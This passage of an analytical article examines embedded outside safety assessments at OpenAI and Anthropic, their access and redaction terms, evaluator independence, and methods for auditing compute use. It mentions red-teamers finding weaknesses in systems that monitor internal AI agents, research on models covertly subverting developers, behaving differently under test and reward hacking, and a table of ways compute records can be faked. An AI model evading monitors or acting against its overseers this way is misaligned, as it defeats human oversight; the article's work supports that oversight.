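METR and Redwood were already running another exercise at OpenAI when the investigation began. From 21 July to 11 August, each had one researcher studying the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to the broadcaster CNA, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses in the system.

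OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Readers therefore can't know how much OpenAI removed, whereas the Hugging Face report stated whether anything important was missing.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a monitor's weak points could help somebody get past it. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* reports that METR and Redwood had accepted that the pilot would not provide full public transparency, and that they expect to disclose more in future evaluations. But they could have protected the technical details and still been free to say how much OpenAI had cut.

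OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify this. They tested the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked, so the published findings described a version at least three months old.

If the researchers returned and repeated the same attacks, they would learn whether the patches work. The first exercise was scientific, since the researchers were measuring how well a system performed. The return visit would add a little compliance work, since they would also be checking whether OpenAI had done what it said.

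### Four agreements in November

On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, after Anthropic announced a similar programme. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to fix problems before an assessor published them. The agreements followed on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

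Much of the detail comes from the assessors. Transluce, a non-profit, describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The newsletter thezvi quotes at length from Apollo Research's terms and from OpenAI's post.

| Assessor | Question | Length and team | What OpenAI opens | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Four months, six people | Selected models, training data and results, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two public reports, with redactions |
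| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and can that help to correct bad behaviour? | Not reported | Internal models and systems | Findings as the work goes on |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Not reported | Saved versions of the model, and training, test and monitoring records from that run | Terms not reported |
| Transluce | Do OpenAI's own alignment tests cover the right behaviour, and cover it well? | Six weeks from early December, staff approved by OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | A public report on released models only |

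**Apollo Research** will assess four claims about "subversion", meaning a model covertly working against its developers. The claims are that training did not reward it, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claim about internal use depends on the last one, because if a model could plan subversion without leaving readable traces, finding no attempts in the internal records would prove little. The claim about tests is hard to establish because earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested.

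UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says Apollo will get code, datasets and records of training runs, including the models' reasoning and the rewards they received. Apollo can also send questions to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property, or when providing it is technically infeasible, but has agreed not to withhold material merely because it looks bad.

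**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its researchers will monitor training runs, help debug them, and write mainly for OpenAI's own staff. thezvi comments that this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The research may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm that helps correct a training run is badly placed to audit that run later.

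**METR** will look for misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developers did not intend), including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities, but only within the one run. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a broader assessment of the monitoring system, but have yet to settle the assessment's scope.

**Transluce** will assess whether OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) are adequate. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about models that are available to the public, so the public will have no way to check the testing of internal-only models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

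### How the protocols work

OpenAI says it developed its protocols with input from the assessors. The protocols cover scoping, the on-site environment, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication.

Each assessment starts with an agreed scope. Apollo's covers particular claims, models and periods. Transluce can ask for more access during its assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. But Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Every audit contract should have a term like this. It doesn't require the developer to reveal secrets, and if OpenAI declined nine requests out of ten, readers would know to give the result less weight.

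Transluce works in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI provides devices, computing power and a temporary workspace, but does not pay Transluce. Transluce can run some of its own tools and tests, so it doesn't depend entirely on OpenAI's.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise a concern with the Committee directly. This process is better than letting the managers whose work is under review decide, though the last appeal is still to a part of OpenAI.

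Under the attestation rule, Apollo can publish information from a conversation with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor stopped working for two days during a training run. Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to this. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for a two-day gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If the records fall outside the agreed scope, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions.

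There is a decent case for the rule, because engineers misremember things, repeat rumours and speak confidently about projects they know only slightly. A signed statement from the company is stronger evidence than a remark over lunch. But Apollo will find it hardest to prove independently the things that only staff know. The rule can also expose the source, because Apollo has to tell OpenAI roughly what it heard when it requests an attestation. If only a few approved employees could have said it, the company can guess who did.

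OpenAI also selects which employees talk to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This makes Apollo a poor choice for an employee who wants to report a problem quietly.

The protocols also provide for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period is normally a wait between two jobs that might conflict. It can protect the assessed company, since CNA notes that AI developers worry evaluators will take what they learn to a rival. It can also protect readers of the report, because an assessor who hopes for a job at OpenAI has a reason to be lenient. Disclosure matters for companies as well as individuals. For example, The Information reported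 that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Giving a developer time to fix problems before publication makes sense for a security hole, because publishing it early would help attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that a test was badly designed. If OpenAI improves the test before the report appears, the report should still describe the old test, because OpenAI may have relied on its results when deciding to release models.

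### Does anyone check OpenAI's commitments?

thezvi argues that none of the four assessments does an embedded evaluator's main job, which is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Judging by the assessors' questions, this is correct. Apollo, METR and Transluce are doing scientific work, and Goodfire's task is closer to technical consulting. Nobody has the job of comparing OpenAI's conduct with its safety framework, clause by clause.

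An assessor might still come across a broken commitment. One commitment that could be tested is Altman's statement that OpenAI writes safety cases before major reinforcement learning runs. METR will see records from the largest run, and Transluce will read safety case documents. Someone with both could check whether the safety case was written before the run, provided the practice was already in force by then. But METR and Transluce have separate agreements with OpenAI, and neither has been asked to make the comparison.

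The best prospect is a follow-up by OpenAI and Transluce in early 2027, which would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results inform decisions to release models. If Transluce sees the actual decision records, it could check whether OpenAI followed its own release rules. So far the follow-up is only a shared intention, and its stated subject is still the quality of the tests.

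California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested these allegations yet. Unlike an assessor, a court can order OpenAI to hand over documents.

### What became of employee-like access

OpenAI did not grant assessors employee-like access in November. Transluce, which accepted the terms and had reason to describe them favourably, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In its own post, OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" and presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. According to thezvi, the post does not mention Altman's pledge.

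Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Staff write on Slack without an auditor in mind, so their messages might reveal, for example, doubts that engineers had about a test before a launch. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

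The assessors may have more access than most employees to unreleased checkpoints and unedited model reasoning. These are among a developer's most closely guarded material, and many of OpenAI's staff probably can't open them. But an employee who notices something odd can ask a colleague on another team about it, while an assessor may need permission first.

The harshest objections come from three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired. All three had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, and thezvi reports that they were ostensibly fired for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. They argue that the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants, and that the company is retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements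 in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after what Altman had promised, and nobody had a good answer.

The fired employees' description of the terms fits what Apollo and Transluce have published, though the employees are not neutral witnesses and outsiders can't tell whether the three dismissals were justified. Justified or not, the dismissals could also affect the assessments directly, because an engineer who knows that colleagues lost their jobs over information shared with outside researchers will probably say less to Apollo.

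Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of the scope or give each assessor different terms. Different terms are defensible when assessors are studying different questions, since an interpretability team doesn't need the same records as a team reviewing tests. The more serious complaint is that OpenAI decides what assessors may see.

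In October, METR had proposed a much broader assessment of a developer's alignment. METR envisaged a wide survey of misalignment, including analysis of internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, to work out the worst that a developer's AI agents might plausibly do. For experiments on unreleased models, it wanted access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the November assessment is "less expansive".

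A survey would matter because a single run, however large, is a poor sample. If OpenAI's models misbehaved mainly in smaller runs or in everyday internal use, METR could do excellent work and still find little of the misbehavior. Apollo will look at internal use, but only for subversion.

OpenAI says its protocols balance deep access against security, confidentiality, oversight and the independence of the assessments. It told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. However, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is at least a partial standard. It covers the minimum conditions evaluators need, and Transluce will use it to document its working conditions. AEF-1 doesn't set out how OpenAI should run a four-month stay, but readers can use it to compare one assessor's terms with another's.

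Security is a good reason for escorts, company devices and background checks on assessors. It is also a fair reason to keep outsiders from browsing Slack, which is likely to contain personnel matters, legal advice and customers' secrets as well as safety discussions. OpenAI could instead let assessors request searches on a stated topic and have a lawyer remove the private material. Security is a weaker reason for OpenAI to choose which engineers an assessor may speak to, since Apollo's team will already have access to unreleased models. A company escort could sit in on conversations to keep them from straying into other projects, although the engineer would then be speaking in front of the employer.

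## METR and Accenture inside Anthropic

On paper, Anthropic has given METR much freer access than OpenAI gave any of its assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that on 15 October 2026, a month before OpenAI's agreements, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is also encouraging staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. OpenAI restricts Apollo's conversations with its staff much more tightly.

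The internal risk teams are a sensible benchmark for METR's access, because METR can then test Anthropic's claims about risk against much the same evidence that those teams see. But METR will also miss evidence that those teams don't see. If a product group keeps an awkward test result from them, METR probably won't see it either unless somebody mentions it. The encouragement to staff is therefore valuable, though it is weaker than a promise of privacy. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

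### Three tiers of access

Anthropic is developing three tiers for its outside evaluators. CNA and UA.News describe them as follows.

| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A narrow investigation | Not described in detail | Models, safety practices and risk management |
| Information | The least of the three | More than the first tier | Close to what an employee sees |
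| Publication | Only with Anthropic's approval | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly object | Similar to the second tier |
| Who is in it | SecureBio | Nobody named | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review, which gives SecureBio an incentive to be agreeable.

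The need for approval is a serious weakness of the first tier. If Anthropic can refuse permission to publish, the public may see only favourable reviews, so those reviews deserve less weight. Anthropic could fix this by promising at the outset to let the evaluator publish its conclusion, whatever it is, while keeping the right to remove dangerous details.

Anthropic hasn't publicly assigned a tier to Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. When it announced the partnership with Faculty in September, it described embedded evaluators as having "access comparable to an employee's". By mid-October only METR had such access. Anthropic said its other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It was also in talks with Hugging Face.

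### What Anthropic can remove

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions within narrowly defined categories, which include customer data, information covered by attorney-client privilege, and details of model architecture (the design of a model's network). METR may then tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the material.

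Accounts differ on whether these categories limit what METR can see or only what it can publish. An early report from CNA treats them as material Anthropic can remove before publication, while a later one calls the same material "off limits" to METR. Suppose a safeguard fails because of a quirk in a model's architecture. METR may never find the flaw if it can't see the architecture. If it can see the architecture but not publish it, METR can still report that the safeguard fails, explain that Anthropic removed the reason, and say whether the reason matters.

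There are decent grounds for all three exclusions. Customers may have shared their data on the understanding that outsiders wouldn't read it, and a rival would want to see the architecture. Legal privilege needs the most watching, because METR is there partly to report on incidents, and much of the paperwork from a security incident could become privileged if Anthropic's lawyers run the inquiry.

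When METR objects to a redaction, readers will be unable to tell who is right. A referee bound to secrecy could read the full text and say whether the redacted passage fell within the agreed categories. Neither CNA nor UA.News mentions such a referee, so Anthropic seems to decide what the text includes, though METR has the right to complain.

### What METR has found at Anthropic

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's work on narrower terms for about a year before the October announcement. It assessed Anthropic's written arguments in a 2025 pilot risk report, a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and part of a company-wide risk report from February 2026. Separately, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of its research.

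In its review of the February report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of AI automating its research and development. Anthropic's argument relied partly on a survey about how staff used its models. The survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought the argument overlooked ways in which AI could substantially accelerate research.

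For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received a draft of an internal Anthropic review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR notes that Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any specific redactions. But the risk report relied heavily on evidence that was never public, including internal tests and the survey, so an outsider might be unable to check the report even if nothing in it were redacted.

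METR went much deeper between 12 August and 29 October, when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published the results on 5 November. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it could see, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, counts of staff and code, and internal documents. METR also held about 15 interviews, which by agreement excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic declined a small number of METR's requests for information.

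METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

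These estimates could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. METR gave little weight to Slack polls in which employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, because they had put little effort into their answers and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. This was consistent with its criticism of the survey in May.

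In the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released, a correction that an outsider testing only public products could not have made.

METR submitted a report of roughly 100 pages. Before the public saw it, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, along with the detailed description of the data METR had used. METR could say that its conclusions depended on the missing evidence, but according to Infobae, it acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

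Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a good one if the speedup is as risky as METR fears. But the redactions protect both the public and Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and nobody outside the company can tell which reason mattered more.

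McCandlish also said that the review began well before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it. The distinction matters because Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November report, while the October categories described in the press include commercial sensitivity only where it concerns architecture. If METR did the same study under the October terms, it should be able to publish much more of it. If Anthropic still removed most of the key evidence, the categories would be looser than they sound. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR has promised to describe openly the scope, access and limitations of its embedded work.

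The November study was scientific, but it bears on Anthropic's compliance with its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report, Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. This was her own comment, not a formal audit finding. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

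A compliance auditor would then want to know when Anthropic's staff first had figures like METR's, and whether the company took the steps its policy requires. METR may be able to answer these questions, because its embedded team can report on Anthropic's practices. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can verify whether a company is keeping its safety commitments, a job that none of OpenAI's November assessors has.

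### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, while METR funds its own work. Faculty leads Accenture's work, which includes evaluating models, trying to make them misbehave, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

That averages at least $200 million a year from each company. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 3 audit costs several million dollars a year, so the money would pay for far more than an audit of one developer. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, the deal allows Accenture to work with other developers and Anthropic to bring in other evaluators. The companies also expect to spend the billions, which is weaker than committing to spend a fixed sum by a fixed date.

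According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic says it is funding the work itself because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. If developers had to pay into a pool and somebody else chose the evaluator, the evaluator would be less likely to lose income over a harsh report. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose who reviews them.

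METR is funded by donations, and its *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It does accept free model access and tokens from AI companies, which it also uses for its research and engineering. A developer could withdraw this benefit, but it seems a much smaller problem than a fee, because METR doesn't depend on Anthropic to pay its salaries.

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, leading AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and no payment should depend on its findings. The letter allows a developer to pay for an evaluation, so Anthropic's direct funding doesn't by itself break these conditions.

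Accenture has a commercial interest in its clients' confidence in Claude. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with a dedicated practice built around Claude and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). Faculty, the specialist Accenture unit doing the evaluation, could damage clients' confidence by publishing an unfavorable report. Using a separate unit helps a little, but Accenture owns both Faculty and the practice that sells Claude services.

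Anthropic presents Accenture's experience as a strength, because a firm that deploys AI in many industries knows how businesses use it. This is a fair point about competence, but it doesn't address the concern about independence. Anthropic also says that using independent evaluators does not reduce its own responsibility for its models' safety. Illinois will bar an auditor and a developer from having financial interests in each other. If Accenture sought that auditing work, the state might have to decide whether its joint business group with Anthropic counts as a financial interest.

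David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This addresses the most obvious conflict, but not funding from investors who aren't executives, or personal friendships. Publishing the relevant donors and personal relationships with each report would let readers judge for themselves. In its May review, METR told Anthropic that a risk report did not support its own conclusion, which is some evidence of METR's independence.

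### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the permanent inspectors whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The physical arrangement is similar in that outsiders sit in the building, see routine documents and can follow a decision as people make it instead of reconstructing it a year later.

METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas bank examiners act for a regulator, and a bank can't replace them with a friendlier firm. If Anthropic refuses to show METR something, METR can report the refusal but can't compel the company to hand it over. Congress does have that power, and thezvi suggests that it subpoena Anthropic for the full version of the November report.

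METR's team is also smaller than those that examine large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and a process refined over decades. The six METR researchers would have to read a stream of risk reviews, training documents and incident reports while designing their own tests, and he expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up.

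Krell is right that six people can't cover everything, but they don't have to if they choose well what to examine. METR could follow one release decision from the first test to the final approval, or draw a random sample of incidents and check how staff handled each. It could then report with some confidence on what it examined, but it would be wrong to present the result as clearing the whole company.

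People who share an office for years become friends and start to accept the local way of doing things. Anthropic wants its employees to treat METR's team much like colleagues, which is good for candour but makes this more likely. Adding staff would not solve the problem, but rotation would help. METR could replace two of the six team members every few months, though the newcomers would need time to learn the systems.

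Anthropic's arrangement compares more favorably with bank supervision on publication. Bank examiners report mainly to their regulator, and the public rarely sees their reports, whereas METR can publish without approval. But a regulator can order a bank to change, while METR's readers can only put pressure on Anthropic. The arrangement would be closer to bank supervision if METR sent an unredacted copy of its report to a government body with the power to act on it.

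### Whether METR could check compute use

Anthropic evidently regards some information about compute as sensitive, although compute isn't among the redaction categories that CNA and UA.News list. In its November study, METR considered whether a shortage of compute for training or experiments might slow Anthropic down, and Anthropic removed the analysis of such bottlenecks from the public version.

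METR nevertheless stated publicly that it was confident faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It based this on training compute figures in many areas, data on how efficiently Anthropic used its processors, and spending on AI agents over time. An evaluator can evidently answer a question about compute in public without disclosing the number of processors.

Embedded access could probably also show whether Anthropic kept to its six-week training delay. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR knows roughly when three unreleased models finished training: one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. To check the delay, METR would also need start dates, which an assessor with internal access could look for in training records and ask engineers to confirm. METR would also have to judge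 whether any work labelled an experiment during those six weeks was really the start of a new model.

A pledge like OpenAI's 20% would be much harder to check. METR would need the total compute Anthropic used, including in other companies' data centres, and a record of what each large job was for. Figures for broad areas such as reinforcement learning wouldn't separate safety research from product training. Anthropic's risk teams may not have job-by-job records, because they can judge how dangerous a model is without knowing how many GPU-hours every other team used. So METR might have to ask for more than its benchmark provides, and it would still rely on logs from Anthropic's own systems.

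## Checking how computing power was used

Anthropic had given METR the figures, so METR could say publicly that extra training compute had not caused Anthropic's speedup. To test such figures, an auditor has to find out how much computing power the developer used, what it was used for, and whether the developer left any out. A developer can be honest about one of these and misleading about another, for example by reporting every GPU-hour correctly but labeling a product run as safety research.

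*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed, similarly separates declared from undeclared use. A cheating operator could lie about what it ran, declare a forbidden job and hope nobody notices the breach, run undeclared work on a known cluster, or own a secret cluster. Because a cheater needs only one of these to work, the check is roughly as strong as its weakest part.

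### The records and how to fake them

An auditor will mostly work from six kinds of record. The scheduler, listed first in the table, is the software that shares out processors among jobs.

| Record | What it helps to establish | How someone could falsify it | What could expose this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs | Quantity and, weakly, purpose | Delete a job, or run a product job under a safety project's name | Power readings and bills for a missing job; code and outputs for a mislabelled one |
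| Cloud bills | Quantity | Leave out an account or a provider | A statement direct from the provider; payments in the company's accounts |
| Chip inventories | Undeclared use | Omit a building, or count machines that don't work | Purchase and shipping records; tests of randomly chosen machines |
| Power readings | Undeclared use | Run the declared work on less energy and use the rest for hidden work, or add an unmetered generator | A rerun of the declared job; inspection of cables and cooling |
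| Checkpoints | Whether the declared run happened | Supply files from a different run | Training resumed from one checkpoint, to see if it arrives at the next |
| Training code | Purpose and quantity | Hand over a cleaned-up copy | The code's edit history; a rerun; interviews with its authors |

Two records support each other only if the same person couldn't easily change both. In many data centres, the team that runs the cluster probably keeps both the scheduler log and the power data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. An invoice from a chip supplier is better evidence because it comes from another company and passes through the finance department.

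Inspectors can be deceived even when they count servers in person. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas that carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors check the credentials of the people who meet them, test that the equipment works, and inspect the labels for tampering.

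### A worked reconciliation

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. (The figures in this example are invented.) Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and the active ones are those that help to process any one token, which is a word or part of a word. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token: two when the model makes a prediction and four when the training program works out how to correct it. The declared run therefore needed about:

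6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

To convert this into processor time, the auditor needs the processors' peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of the peak that the job achieved. Avellar and Grunewald use the same relationship in the other direction, to estimate a cloud customer's compute from its processor time:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of processors

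With a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, one GPU-hour provides about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the run should have taken about 25.3 million GPU-hours. The meter shows 31 million. The extra 5.7 million GPU-hours, 18% of the metered total, would be enough at the same utilisation to train a second model with 90 billion active parameters on the same data.

But the size of the gap depends heavily on the 40%.

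| Utilisation | Expected GPU-hours | Gap from the metered 31 million |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 28.9 million | 2.1 million |
| 40% | 25.3 million | 5.7 million |
| 45% | 22.5 million | 8.5 million |

If utilisation was just under 33%, the gap disappears, so the auditor has to measure utilisation. She can't calculate it by dividing the declared operations by the metered hours, because that would give 32.6% and make the two figures match no matter what the developer did with the missing time.

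A better method is for the auditor to choose a checkpoint herself, restart training from it on the same kind of machines, and compare the number of tokens processed per second with the speed in the original training log. In this example, each processor should handle about 165 tokens a second at 40% utilisation, but only about 134 at 32.6%. If the replay is much faster, either the original run had technical problems, which should appear in the fault logs, or something else was using the machines.

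Utilisation also has two easily confused meanings. Processors often repeat calculations during training because repeating one can be quicker than fetching the stored result from memory. Baker and colleagues distinguish model FLOP utilisation, which counts only unique operations, from hardware FLOP utilisation, which includes the repeats. The factor of six covers only unique operations, so the auditor needs model utilisation. If she mistakenly used a hardware utilisation of 50%, she would expect only 20.2 million GPU-hours, and the apparent gap would nearly double to 10.8 million.

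Suppose the replay gives a model utilisation of 38%. The declared run then accounts for 26.6 million GPU-hours, leaving 4.4 million to explain. Large training projects have plenty of ordinary overheads, and the final reconciliation might look like this:

| Item | Million GPU-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Declared run at 38% utilisation | 26.6 | Replay, checkpoints, training log |
| Work repeated after crashes | 1.6 | Fault logs and restart times |
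| Trial runs and abandoned attempts | 1.2 | Scheduler entries and saved outputs |
| Processors reserved but idle | 0.7 | Scheduler entries and low power readings |
| Tests of checkpoints | 0.5 | Dated test results |
| Unexplained | 0.4 | None |
| **Metered total** | **31.0** | |

The auditor should also consider whether the declaration is wrong. At 40% utilisation, an extra 3.4 trillion tokens of training would fully explain the original gap. The log of data loaded by the training program and the step count in the last checkpoint should both show any extra training.

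The unexplained 0.4 million GPU-hours equal about 550 processors running for a month. That is only 1.3% of the total, so it hardly matters if the developer promised a large share of its compute to safety. But it could matter a lot if the developer promised not to train a certain kind of dangerous model and a small run would be enough to make one.

Whether a training run crosses Illinois's threshold of 10²⁶ operations can also depend on utilisation. On the processors in this example, a log of 75 million GPU-hours would mean about 9.3 × 10²⁵ operations at 35% utilisation, which is below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁶ at 45%, which is above it.

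### When the developer may be cheating

A developer that wants to hide compute has a reason to claim low utilisation, because an inefficient run would account for more processor hours. Baker and colleagues describe three ways an auditor can address this. The auditor can assume that the declared work ran efficiently and make the developer explain any extra hours, estimate the number of operations from physical measurements such as power use, or check that the processors' power use has the pattern that the declared work should produce.

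Assuming a figure for efficiency needs the least equipment, but it can be unfair to honest developers. Baker and colleagues note that training runs commonly achieve around 50% model utilisation. If the auditor in the example assumed 50% when the true figure was 38%, the developer would have to explain 6.4 million GPU-hours that were lost to slow code. They suggest that the auditor use a figure developers can achieve in practice, and help slow developers reach it. For a voluntary audit, a replay is simpler, and if the result is low, the auditor can ask why.

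### On a public supercomputer

Researchers who use a public supercomputer don't run its scheduler, so they can't easily delete a job from the log. The supercomputer's host can give an auditor a record of which account used which processors and for how long. But the auditor needs the right to see this record, and a separate right to examine what the researcher did.

The University of Bristol, which hosts the British AI supercomputer Isambard-AI, publishes an excerpt from the terms of its grant from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public research funder. The terms allow UKRI, or someone it appoints, to inspect financial and other records to verify that the university spent the grant properly. UKRI can also visit the project team and demand accounts examined by an independent professional auditor.

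If UKRI asks, the university must provide information about the project's results for up to seven years after the grant ends. It must tell UKRI within a month if it decides to open a formal misconduct investigation connected with the project, and it must report allegations of fraud as soon as it learns of them. UKRI can also require a final report within three months of the grant's end, and it won't consider another application from the grant holder while that report is overdue.

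All these duties bind the university as host. The grant pays for buying the machine, running it and managing access to it, and its definition of the project explicitly excludes the users' own research. UKRI's inspectors could therefore check whether the university spent the money properly, but their right to inspect grant spending doesn't clearly extend to a user's training code. An auditor who wanted to inspect that code would have to look for a right to do so in the access terms the user accepted.

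The grant terms for Isambard-AI forbid commercial use, such as a start-up training its next product. The university must make every reasonable effort to ensure that users don't do research for private or commercial gain. Otherwise the permitted purpose is broad, covering AI safety research as well as computing for universities, non-profit research organisations and public bodies. A university chemist can therefore use the machine for work that has nothing to do with AI safety.

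The host's logs would only partly help catch the start-up. They might show that an academic account used 50,000 GPU-hours, but not that the resulting model went into a product six months later. To check that, an auditor would have to compare the checkpoint saved on the supercomputer with the commercial model, which the start-up keeps.

Europe's EuroHPC supercomputers and the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) also give researchers computing time. Their terms may differ from Bristol's, so an auditor would need to read both the funder's agreement with the host and the host's agreement with the user.

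### In a developer's own data centre

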